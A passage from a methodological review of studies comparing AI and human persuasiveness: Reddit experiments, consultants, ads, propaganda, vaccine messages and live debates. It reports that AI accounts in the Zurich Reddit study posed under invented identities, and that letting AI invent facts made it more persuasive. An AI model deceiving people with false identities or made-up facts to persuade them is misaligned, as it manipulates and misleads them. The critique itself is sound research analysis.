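By adding enough weak commenters to the comparison group, a researcher could move an AI from average to the top 1%, even though the AI has not improved and the same 10 people still beat it every time. An AI could therefore score at the 80th percentile among everyone who comments and still lose to most of the forum's serious arguers. To reach the 80th percentile among people with dozens of deltas, it would have to beat most of them.

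In the Zurich results, the AI's percentile depended on the comparison group. The community-aligned AI won deltas on 9% of posts, which put it in the 89th percentile among active users but the 75th among experts. The share of people who beat it rose from 11% to 25%. The personalised AI's percentile fell only from 99.4 to 98.2, but the share of people who beat it tripled, from 0.6% to 1.8%. Near the top of the scale, the share of people above the AI is more informative than the percentile.

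Even the expert group may include users who are not especially persuasive, because someone can collect 30 deltas by commenting a lot. At the average rate of 2.7%, that takes about 1,100 top-level replies, which a devoted user could write in a few years. The experts were better than other active users on the whole, or the community-aligned AI would not have dropped. Still, choosing experts by their success rate in an earlier period, rather than by their total deltas, would have made the test harder.

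Including every user would also distort the comparison, because someone who has commented once has a success rate of either 0% or 100%. If every user had written a single reply, about 2.7% of them would have a perfect record, and any AI with mixed results would rank near the 97th percentile, however persuasive it was. The minimum of 30 comments reduces this problem, and the Zurich team found that its results held with other minimums. But even with 30 comments, a person of average ability has a 44% chance of winning no deltas, so individual scores are still imprecise.

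The percentiles may also depend on which comments count. For the human average of 2.7%, the Zurich team counted only top-level replies and credited a reply if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favors the humans. The abstract gives no such rule for individual users and describes their scores only as the share of their comments that won a delta. If follow-up comments counted as separate attempts, users' success rates would be too low and the AI's percentile too high. For example, someone who won a delta after one top-level reply and four follow-ups would have a success rate of 20% for a single successful conversation.

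The researchers said their best results surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness and approached thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Neither claim follows from a high rank among Reddit users, even very active ones, and the study included no professional persuaders.

### Whether the AI and the humans faced the same task

In the Zurich experiment, AI replies appeared in the same threads as human ones and competed for the same poster's attention. But the human rate of 2.7% in the headline comparison comes from the whole community, and the percentiles use data from the year before. Posts were randomly assigned to different versions of the AI but not to AI or human replies, so only the comparison between AI versions is a true experiment.

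The comparison would favor the AI if it answered easier posts. The system skipped any post that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which would have removed many arguments about current news. People could still answer those posts, and may have won more or fewer deltas on them than on others. The AI may also have benefited from replying quickly, since a poster may read the first few replies more carefully than later ones. The team reported similar results across topics and after adjusting for how soon each reply appeared, which makes both explanations less likely. Comparing each AI reply only with the human replies beneath the same post would have been a more direct check.

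OpenAI's evaluators judged human and AI replies to posts from the same collection, outside any live thread, so neither side could gain from replying early. But this also kept people from responding to the poster's objections and winning the delta later in the thread, as they can on the forum and may have been good at. The evaluators instead rated a single written argument, a format that suits a language model.

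The AI and the Reddit users differed far more in effort than in their choice of posts. In the Zurich study, the AI wrote 16 drafts and submitted the one judged best, while a Reddit user normally writes one draft. Users had the advantage of choosing which posts to answer, though, so they could avoid subjects on which they had nothing to say.

The AI also used false identities, which an honest commenter would not do. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that its accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People on Reddit can invent life stories too, but most probably don't do so whenever it would help. In Anthropic's earlier test, the instructions that allowed made-up facts produced the most persuasive arguments, which suggests that being free to invent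 things could make the AI more persuasive. The abstract does not report how often the AI used a false identity or how it performed without one.

Low-effort human replies would have to be very common to explain the result by themselves. Suppose that some human replies are throwaway remarks with no chance of winning a delta, and the rest are serious attempts. If half are throwaways, the serious replies succeed 5.4% of the time, less than a third of the generic AI's 16.8%. For serious human replies to match the generic AI, about 84% of all top-level replies would have to be throwaways. To match the community-aligned version, 70% would have to be. Either figure is possible on a free internet forum, and the only way to find out would be to recruit some of the forum's best arguers and ask them to try as hard as they could.

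## Political consultants writing to order

Political consultants persuade people for a living, so they ought to be harder for an AI to beat than crowdworkers or Reddit users. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked eight consultants from American firms to write short political messages, then compared those messages with ones by GPT-4. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive on average, but most of the difference came from right-leaning messages, and all eight consultants were Democrats.

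### The experiment and its lopsided result

The researchers picked three issues that split Americans by party: vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants, and whether US elections are rigged. The consultants wrote three messages for each side of each issue, 18 in all. They had to keep each message under 200 words and try their best to win the reader's agreement. GPT-4 was told to aim for about 187 words, the consultants' average, but wrote about 171, so it didn't win by writing more.

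The study ran in late 2023 with 4,955 American adults, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read one message on each issue and then rated their support for the stance on several 0–100 scales. Each reader's three messages came either all from the consultants or all from GPT-4. The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand, which made their estimates somewhat less precise.

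The researchers also had GPT-4 write as a Democrat and as a Republican, to test whether people find their own party's language more persuasive. Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than those GPT-4 wrote without a partisan role.

Plain GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement, such as the claim that elections are rigged, and by 2.4 points when arguing against one. Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers had preregistered only the comparison between the consultants and the party-matched version. The "for" and "against" groups each mix left-leaning and right-leaning stances, which hides the main pattern, so the table sorts the messages by political side instead. Positive numbers mean GPT-4 was more persuasive than the consultants.

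| Stance of the message | Plain GPT-4's lead | Party-matched GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.1 | +6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| **Average, right-leaning** | **+4.6** | **+5.8** |
| Elections are not rigged | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | +1.5 | +1.2 |
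| **Average, left-leaning** | **+0.8** | **−0.5** |

All the right-leaning leads were statistically significant, though plain GPT-4's lead on deportations was no longer significant after a correction for testing several issues. None of the left-leaning differences was significant. A real gap is still possible, since the p-value for the messages in favour of vaccine mandates implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to +4.6 points.

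Plain GPT-4 is the fairer comparison for the consultants, because they wrote one message for everybody, while the party-matched version wrote separately for Democrats and Republicans. Similar shares of readers also thought an AI had probably written the messages, at 27% for plain GPT-4 and 25% for the consultants.

### Democrats writing for the right

The researchers had trouble recruiting conservative consultants, so every right-leaning message came from someone whose party mostly opposes its stance. Bai and colleagues had avoided this problem with their crowdworkers by letting only supporters of a policy write in favour of it.

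The consultants may have made less effort for the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues compared message lengths and found no sign of this, since the right-leaning messages averaged 184 words and the left-leaning ones 188. But length is weak evidence of effort when the instructions limit it, and a professional could spend anywhere from ten minutes to an afternoon on 184 words. The time spent on each message, or the number of specific facts in it, would be a better measure. Anyone could count the facts, because the researchers have published all the messages.

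People may also argue less well for things they don't believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and give speakers 15 minutes to prepare. Debaters whose beliefs were closer to their assigned side received higher scores. This doesn't prove that belief improved their speeches, because they answered the survey on each topic after preparing, and a debater who had just thought of a strong argument might both believe it and speak well. The study also found that preparing a case moves people's beliefs towards it, which would have made the consultants' task a little easier. But disbelief may be a bigger handicap for consultants who work for one party, because debaters regularly practise arguing for either side and these consultants don't.

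Political experience may not help people much in writing arguments for a side they oppose. *The straw man effect* (2022) describes a game in which partisans were paid to write the most common arguments for and against Barack Obama's health care law. They imitated their opponents poorly, and their imitations were milder than the opponents' own arguments. Politically sophisticated people described their own side's arguments better, but not the other side's. The game measured how accurate the imitations were, not how persuasive, and milder arguments might even persuade more people.

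People also tend to argue from their own values. TIME describes an experiment in which 74% of liberals who tried to convince conservatives to support same-sex marriage appealed to values that liberals favour, such as fairness. This is often a mistake. Stanford News (2015) reports research by Feinberg and Willer that found messages work better when they fit the audience's values. If arguing from their own values had been the consultants' main problem, they should have done worst with Republican readers.

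The consultants trailed GPT-4 most among Democrats. *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* reports that the party-matched GPT-4 beat them among Democratic readers by 13.0 points on rigged elections, 8.4 on deportations and 7.4 on opposing vaccine mandates. Since half the readers were Democrats, the overall leads in the table imply gaps of only about 0.4, 1.3 and 4.4 points among Republicans. Many Republicans probably agreed with these stances already and had less room to move. GPT-4 may also have found reasons that appeal to Democrats. For example, a Democrat who doesn't believe votes were stolen might still call elections rigged because of gerrymandering or wealthy donors. Writing in the voice of the reader's party explains only part of the gap, since it gave GPT-4 3.7 of the 13.0 points on rigged elections.

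The experiment can't show that the consultants' beliefs caused the asymmetry, because none of them was a Republican. GPT-4 may have been better at right-leaning arguments regardless of what the consultants believed. AI models may also argue better for positions they already favour, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using an AI judge. The left-leaning and right-leaning messages also came from partly different people. Eight consultants wrote 18 messages, so at most two can have covered all six stances.

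An experiment with consultants from both parties, each writing for every stance, could separate these explanations. If the consultants' beliefs explain the result, Republicans should match GPT-4 on right-leaning messages and do worse than it on left-leaning ones. If GPT-4 is better at right-leaning arguments, it should beat Republicans on right-leaning messages too.

Whether it is unfair to assign people a side they reject depends on what the researcher wants to know. Lawyers and advertising agencies often argue for clients they disagree with, but political consultants in the United States mostly work for one party. The left-leaning messages are therefore the better guide for a campaign deciding whether to replace its consultants with GPT-4, and on those messages the consultants and GPT-4 were about equally persuasive. In the later live-chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the elite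 debaters voted for the stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and were still less persuasive than newer AI models.

### Eighteen messages by eight people

Adding more readers can't make up for having too few messages. For each stance, the table compares three messages by consultants with three by plain GPT-4. If one consultant wrote a weak message about deportations, about a third of the people who read consultants' messages for that stance saw it.

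The analysis doesn't seem to have allowed for this. The researchers used mixed-effects models, a type of regression that can account for several sources of random variation at once, but they mention only variation within and between readers, not between messages or writers. The simulation they used to plan the study's size also varied only the readers. Their p-values therefore indicate whether the result would probably hold with new readers of the same messages, not whether it would hold with new messages.

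Suppose, for illustration, that the true effects of different messages by the same kind of author have a standard deviation of 2 points. GPT-4's 3.0-point lead when arguing for a statement is based on nine messages from each kind of author, so chance differences between messages add a standard error of 2 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.94 points. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 1.1 points from variation among readers alone. The combined standard error is √(1.1² + 0.94²) ≈ 1.45 points, which widens the margin of error from about ±2.2 points to ±2.8.

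The 3.0-point lead would then be barely significant, and the 2.4-point lead when arguing against a statement would no longer be significant. If the messages varied by 3 points instead of 2, the margin would be about ±3.5 and neither lead would be significant. The average lead of 4.6 points on right-leaning messages would remain significant in both cases. Even these margins may be too narrow, because messages by the same consultant are probably alike, so 18 messages from eight people contain less information than 18 from different people.

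One unusually good or bad persuader mattered less in the later live-chat experiments, because they included 56 elite debaters and used a statistical model that let results vary from one persuader to another.

The eight consultants were not a representative sample, and better statistics would not change that. They were the ones who agreed to write for a university study, and the most successful consultants may have been too busy or too expensive. The researchers required experience in political messaging but did not ask for evidence that anyone's messages had worked. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a few Democratic consultants, writing brief messages on request about three issues, did not outperform GPT-4.

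### Expert writers without a campaign behind them

Hackenburg and colleagues offer two further explanations for GPT-4's success. Consultants may be more used to writing slogans, speeches and debate rebuttals than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. They may also normally work in groups and spend weeks or months on their material. Neither explains the asymmetry, because an unfamiliar format and a lack of colleagues would weaken left-leaning and right-leaning messages alike. But they could explain why the consultants did no better than GPT-4 when writing for their own side. To test this, researchers could randomly give half of a group of consultants two weeks, a partner and a budget for testing drafts, and have the rest write alone.

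Hiring a consultant for an experiment is different from getting what a consulting firm would produce for a client. The consultants in the experiment had only their own experience and a one-sentence request, whereas a campaign can poll voters, find out which objections worry them, test several drafts and drop the ones that fail. How much the testing adds depends on how well consultants can pick the best draft without it.

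GPT-4 also worked without a campaign's support. It wrote from a short prompt, and the researchers say that repeated rounds of writing and testing could have made its messages more persuasive. The conditions were similar for both sides, but they were less typical for the consultants, because people ordinarily give a chatbot a short request and consultants don't ordinarily write alone from one.

The consultants may also have had less reason to try hard. Most would write for the researchers only anonymously, so they could not damage their reputations with a weak message or win clients with a strong one. The study reports no bonus for success, whereas the crowdworkers in the experiments by Bai and colleagues were competing for $100.

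Hackenburg and colleagues gave the consultants almost the same writing task as those crowdworkers. But they did not include any lay writers, so the experiment can't show whether the consultants were more persuasive than ordinary people. With a lay group, it could have been a good way to measure what professional experience adds. The consultants may have been much better, or their experience may have made little difference to a task this short.

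Someone who needed 200 words by the end of the day in late 2023 could have got about as good a message from GPT-4 as from one of these consultants, at least on the consultants' own side of an issue. The result doesn't measure current AI, because GPT-4 is several generations old. The study also leaves open how AI compares with professional work made in the normal way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, which are one example of such work.

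## Finished advertisements and official messages

Campaigns, health agencies and propagandists constantly release persuasive material, which researchers can use as a human baseline without hiring anyone. Professionals made this material in their usual way and judged it good enough to publish, unlike the work of consultants hired to write for a study. But they made it before the experiment, for their own audience and purpose, and a finished video or leaflet can't respond to what a viewer or reader says.

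### Four chatbots and a 43-second video

The main comparison with campaign advertising comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le of Yale University. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of two policies. One would let illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition that state colleges charge residents, and the other would raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

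Some people watched a 43-second video of an advocate arguing for the tuition policy. Others had a text chat with an AI that argued for it (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4), and the control group watched an unrelated video. Afterwards everyone rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the share who agreed at all.

The chats raised that share by 20.3 percentage points compared with the control group, and the video raised it by 13.5. Every model had a larger effect than the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Between 1.4% and 2.0% of people dropped out of the chats, compared with 0.4% for the video, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of almost 7 points.

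These effects look much larger than those on the 0–100 scales in earlier sections, partly because the researchers counted even a move from neutral to mild agreement as a new supporter. On the five-point scale itself, the chats moved people by 0.57 of a point and the video by 0.42. The AI's lead over the video is 37% on that scale, compared with 50% when counting new supporters.

The AI's score is an average over four models and two sets of instructions, so the researchers didn't favor the AI by picking its best version. But the human score comes from a single video, and the result doesn't show whether that video was a strong or weak example of campaign advertising.

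### The advertisement that did not play

The AI argued against the minimum wage increase and raised the share of people opposed to it by 13.6 points. An advertisement making the same case was meant to provide the human comparison, but because of a technical fault, the participants assigned to it saw a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le moved those participants to the control group and took the human result from a March 2025 experiment, in which the same advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points.

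The August participants were slightly younger than the March participants, included more women (62% against 57%) and were more favourable to in-state tuition for illegal immigrants. These differences could change an advertisement's average effect if it works better on some kinds of people than on others. Reweighting corrects for this by giving more weight to the March participants who resemble the August group.

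Suppose an advertisement persuades 14% of older viewers and 4% of younger ones, so its effect is 9 points in a sample split evenly between them. If a new sample is 30% older and 70% younger, researchers can estimate the effect for that mix without showing the advertisement again. They give each older viewer in the original sample a weight of 0.6 and each younger viewer a weight of 1.4, which makes the estimated effect 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7 points.

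Chen, Kalla and Le reweighted on ten characteristics at once, including age, party and opinions on abortion and guns. The advertisement's estimated effect fell from 9.7 points to 5.9, which raised the AI's lead from 3.9 points to 7.7. The drop is large given that the researchers describe the differences between the samples as small. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 points to 0.8, although reweighting normally makes an estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people.

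Without the reweighting, the AI still leads, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from about 0.5 to 7.3 points. The 9.7 therefore deserves as much attention as the 5.9. Reweighting also can't correct for anything the researchers didn't measure in both experiments, such as the effect of five months of news about wages and prices.

### The same video five months earlier

The borrowed figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a study by the same three researchers and others. In two experiments with 10,417 people in total, AI was about as persuasive as videos. The first used Claude 3.5 and a three-minute video of a person explaining their support for immigrants. The second used Claude 3.7 and three short advertisements, including the tuition video that the researchers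 showed again in August.

| Experiment | Human video | Effect of video (points) | Effect of AI chat (points) | Clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024, Claude 3.5 | Tuition, 3 minutes | 15.7 | 15.5 | None |
| March 2025, Claude 3.7 | Tuition, 43 seconds | 19.1 | 20.3 | None |
| March 2025, Claude 3.7 | Minimum wage, 30 seconds | 9.7 | 12.5 | None |
| March 2025, Claude 3.7 | Transgender people's use of restrooms, 60 seconds | 9.8 | 6.0 | Video |
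| August 2025, four models | Tuition, the same 43 seconds | 13.5 | 20.3 | AI |

The March results depended heavily on the choice of advertisement. If the researchers had tested only the restroom video, they would have concluded that advertising is more persuasive than AI. Across all three issues, the AI and the advertisements persuaded about the same share of people, though the advertisements had a small but significant lead on the five-point scale.

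Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change between March and August to more capable models. Yet on tuition the AI's effect was 20.3 points both times, and its lead appeared because the video's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. The results on the five-point scale fit their explanation better. The AI's effect rose from 0.48 to 0.57 and the video's fell from 0.51 to 0.42, so each accounts for about half of the change.

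Chance alone would rarely make the same video's effect drop by 5.6 points, since the margin of error on that difference is about 4.5. The August participants may have been harder to persuade. If so, the newer models were better, because they did as well as Claude 3.7 had with an easier audience. But if chance caused part of the drop, the models may have improved less than the comparison suggests. Either way, the AI's lead over the video within the August experiment is still valid, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

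The AI's instructions had also changed. In December 2024 they were several pages long, stressed listening and compassion, and capped each reply at 60 words. In August the researchers used either a brief request to persuade or instructions to lead with facts, and neither set a word limit. The AI's median output per chat was 287 words on tuition in March and 614 words across both issues in August. Running an older model with the August instructions would have shown how much of any improvement came from the models themselves.

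In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on another 6,157 people. They included no human video this time because the August models had already beaten one. They also had the AI argue only against each person's existing view, so the results aren't directly comparable with the August ones. For a rough comparison with a human-made message, the minimum wage advertisement in March had an effect of 10.1 points among people who had disagreed with it. In November, the effects of the models arguing the same side ranged from 10.2 points for Grok 4, about the same as the advertisement, to 16.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

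### A long chat against a short video

The August chats were interactive and much longer than the tuition video, so the two differed in much more than who made the argument. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 43-second video contains around 110 words. A typical chat had seven turns, with 614 words from the AI and 68 from the participant, and could last more than eight minutes. The AI could also ask participants what was bothering them and respond to it.

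The result therefore shows which tool persuades people more each time someone uses it. A campaign might reasonably want to know that, and can treat the AI's extra length and ability to reply as features of the product. But the result doesn't show who argues better. Per word, the video would be almost four times as persuasive as the AI. That measure is unfair to the AI, because later words in an argument usually add less than earlier ones, but it shows that the winner can depend on the unit. To compare the arguments themselves, researchers could have an AI write a 110-word script and film the same advocate reading it.

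The three-minute video in the December 2024 experiment was closer in length to a chat. A three-minute talk contains roughly 450 words, and Claude 3.5 typically wrote between 230 and 290. The video and the chat were equally persuasive, and a month later both effects had fallen to about 7 points. Claude 3.5 was an older model under a strict word limit, so this result is weak evidence about current AI, but it suggests that some of the AI's later lead came from being compared with much shorter material.

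The ability to reply may matter less than one would expect. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared interactive AI chats with a single generic message written by AI and found no clear evidence that interaction made the AI more persuasive. If that holds for newer models, a chat's advantage over a short video may come more from the amount of material it contains than from the back-and-forth.

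#### Getting people to start the chat

An effect per use also doesn't measure how hard it is to get people to use the tool. People see an advertisement because a campaign pays to show it to them, but they have to choose to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues tested this by running advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that invited people to chat about tuition. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations in which the person typed something. When the researchers offered $1 for taking part, 59% of those who opened the chat still typed nothing.

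The researchers estimated from these trials that AI costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. They assumed that the chatbot's whole effect in the survey would carry over to real life, but for the video they asked 12 experts how much would survive in a real campaign and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer was 14%, which at the same prices would lower the cost of video advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot, and the experts' guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, so none of these costs is reliable. But a tool that is more persuasive per use could easily cost more per persuaded voter.

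### Advertising effects borrowed from other experiments

Some researchers have compared chatbots with advertising by using results from earlier tests of advertisements. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that this was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

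The fourfold figure compares one AI's effect on one group of voters with the effect of the average advertisement, and implies that the average advertisement moved people by about one point. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave Scientific American a more modest summary. He said the chats moved people by a couple of points, which he called substantially more than one would expect from video advertisements. An effect of two points would make the AI about twice as persuasive as the average advertisement.

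Chen, Kalla and Le object to such comparisons because the people and the settings differ between experiments. Their own tuition video, for example, had 1.4 times the effect in March that it had in August, even though the platform, the question and the researchers were the same. An advertising figure from another election, with different candidates and a different survey, could be further off. A 1.4-fold error would leave most of a fourfold lead intact but remove a good part of a twofold one.

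Using a figure from another topic would be much worse. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris AI raised the share of people intending to vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4. Next to those effects, the 13.5 points for the 43-second tuition video would make it look at least six times as persuasive as the chatbot. The difference is probably because most people had firm opinions about Trump and Harris but had hardly thought about tuition fees. Lin and colleagues avoided this mistake by using advertisements from presidential elections.

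Volunteers for an AI chat may also differ from the people who watched the advertisements. In the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee noted that someone willing to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to new arguments than an ordinary voter. Randomly assigning participants to a chat or an advertisement within one experiment would make the two groups comparable.

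### Propaganda articles and vaccination messages

Researchers used finished professional texts as a baseline well before chatbots could hold a long political conversation. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao, Grossman and colleagues (2024) took six English-language articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. One topic was the false claim that Saudi Arabia had helped pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. About 8,200 American adults took part, according to the news report *AI propaganda as effective as the real thing*, and the researchers measured whether they agreed with the article's main claim.

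GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the real propaganda, and the gap closed when a person improved the instructions or picked out the better articles. The policy brief says the articles made with this human help were on average as persuasive as the propaganda or more so, while the abstract of the journal article says only that they matched it under certain conditions. Because these articles came from a person working with GPT-3, they can't show how persuasive GPT-3 is alone.

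Both sides wrote articles, so the format was much fairer than in a contest between a chat and a video. The human texts also suited the test fairly well, since propagandists had written them to make English-speaking readers believe roughly what the survey asked about. But a covert article also has to pass as ordinary news and attract readers, and the experiment measured neither. GPT-3 received the claim it had to promote and could argue for it directly. The propagandists may also have been writing in a second language, which would make them weaker opponents than a domestic campaign's writers.

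*Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3's messages encouraging vaccination against COVID-19 with those released by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main public health agency in the United States. Participants rated GPT-3's messages as more effective and better argued, and reported more positive attitudes after reading them.

This is weaker evidence for AI than it sounds. Participants judged how effective the messages seemed, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone became more willing to be vaccinated. GPT-3's output also varied widely. Some of it was factually wrong, and one message merely advised people to take what they had learned from the vaccine's leaflet to their doctor. The researchers showed participants only the best messages, so GPT-3 had the benefit of human selection.

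The CDC wrote its messages for the right purpose, but for a different audience and under different constraints. A national agency addresses the whole public and is accountable for every word, while GPT-3's messages only had to appeal to survey participants. An official message also normally benefits from its institution's name. In a further experiment, participants trusted messages less when they were labeled as written by an AI than when they were labeled as coming from the CDC.

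A later trial measured intentions instead of impressions and gave both groups similar amounts of time. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers, or who weren't sure whether their children had been. Some parents read their own government's material on the vaccine for at least three minutes. Others chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, after the researchers had told it the parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

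| Condition | Words from the persuader | Immediate effect on intention (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 589–680 | 0.53 | 0.36–0.70 |
| GPT-4o, normal style | 821 on average | 0.48 | 0.30–0.65 |
| GPT-4o, short conversational replies | 373 on average | 0.33 | 0.17–0.49 |

The official text did at least as well as the chatbots, even though it was the same for every parent in a country and the AI could answer individual worries. Health agencies had written it for people deciding about the same vaccine, so its purpose and audience closely matched those of the test. The three-minute minimum did help the official text, because parents who come across such a page on their own may skim it or leave. But the chatbots had the same minimum, and 72 of the 648 parents assigned to them began that stage without finishing it, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned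 to the official text. After 45 days, only parents who had read the official text still reported a higher intention to vaccinate than the control group. Neither the text nor the chatbots had increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

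## Champion debaters and professional canvassers in live chat

Unlike a leaflet, a skilled person in a live conversation can respond to doubts. In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers and found that AI was more persuasive than either group. The first version of the paper, from June, was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The November revision narrowed this to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The change matters because debaters and fundraisers normally persuade people by speaking, not typing.

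### One design for four experiments

The researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees in all. The first three measured attitudes to ten UK policies, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

Persuaders always argued in favour of the policy, and each policy statement included the policy's main drawback. One policy was to raise the state pension age, with the stated drawback that more people would have to do demanding jobs into their late 60s. Others concerned the monarchy, assisted suicide, social media for under-16s and a peace deal in which Ukraine would give up territory. Persuadees answered three questions about the policy on 0–100 scales before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the answers.

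When a persuadee arrived on the study's website, a computer randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat. Every conversation was live, with the human persuaders online during set four-hour windows. The two sides had to take turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second turn. A typical conversation about a policy lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

In each attitude experiment, 5% or fewer of the persuadees matched with a partner left without giving a final answer. In the first two, dropout was slightly higher with human persuaders than with AI, but AI would still have been more persuasive under worst-case assumptions about the missing answers.

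The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the attitude experiments, they had instructions to persuade mainly by providing information. That strategy had been the most effective in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. The debaters had no comparable evidence about what worked. They held practice conversations beforehand, but nobody told them how persuasive they had been.

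The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. They also didn't ask persuadees to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Many could probably tell anyway, since the AI's replies were more than five times as long as the debaters' and arrived almost instantly.

Persuadees' beliefs about whether they were talking to an AI could have contributed to the AI's lead. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics included whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the effect may be different for pensions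 or immigration. If it carries over, some of the AI's lead comes from these beliefs rather than from what it wrote. Telling a random half of the persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI would have shown how much the beliefs contributed.

### Debaters who chose the issues

The 56 debaters had competed for almost nine years on average, and all had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. Hackenburg and colleagues chose debaters because earlier research had found fact-heavy conversations especially good at changing policy attitudes, and debaters train to use many facts quickly.

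The researchers tried hard to help the debaters, who had three weeks' notice, spent about eight hours on research paid at £30 an hour, and held about five practice conversations each with real persuadees. Besides this pay, debaters could win prizes of up to £1,000, and they earned an average of about £159 each in bonuses for individual conversations.

The debaters had also chosen the ten policy stances by vote. This may have helped them less than it seems, because the AI argued for the same stances. Choosing a stance that is easy for everyone to defend raises both scores. To gain an advantage over the AI, the debaters would have needed to pick issues on which they were unusually strong compared with it, and they had no way of knowing which those were.

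The debaters had a persuasive effect of 8.3 points. AI was 4.6 points ahead of them in the pooled analysis (95% CI: 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters did much better than randomly chosen laypeople, who had an effect of 4.7 points, but they had far more preparation and stronger incentives. The experiment can't separate those advantages from debating skill.

AI's lead also depended on the people being persuaded. The researchers combined all the human persuaders from the first two experiments and found that AI led them on each of the ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. The lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 points among those at the 75th, probably because supporters have little room left to move. A study that recruited mostly supporters would have found a much smaller gap between the same humans and the same AI. The lead was also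 somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Coaching debaters with the AI that had beaten them

In board games, people have improved by studying programs that play better than they do. The second experiment tested whether persuaders could do the same. Of the original debaters, 43 came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, while the researchers kept an eye on them through a group chat. The tool let a debater:

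1. Chat with the AI that had beaten them.
2. Read the instructions it had been following.
3. Go through their own conversations from the first experiment, each marked with how far it had shifted the persuadee.
4. Pick any moment in one of those conversations and see what the AI would have said there.

The debaters then argued for the same ten policies again, under the same incentives. The coaching changed how they wrote. Their messages were 19% longer than before, and they made about 50% more checkable factual claims per conversation, though still far fewer than the AI.

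Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group in the study. But in a direct comparison with their earlier performance, the gain was only 1.0 point and not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5). AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

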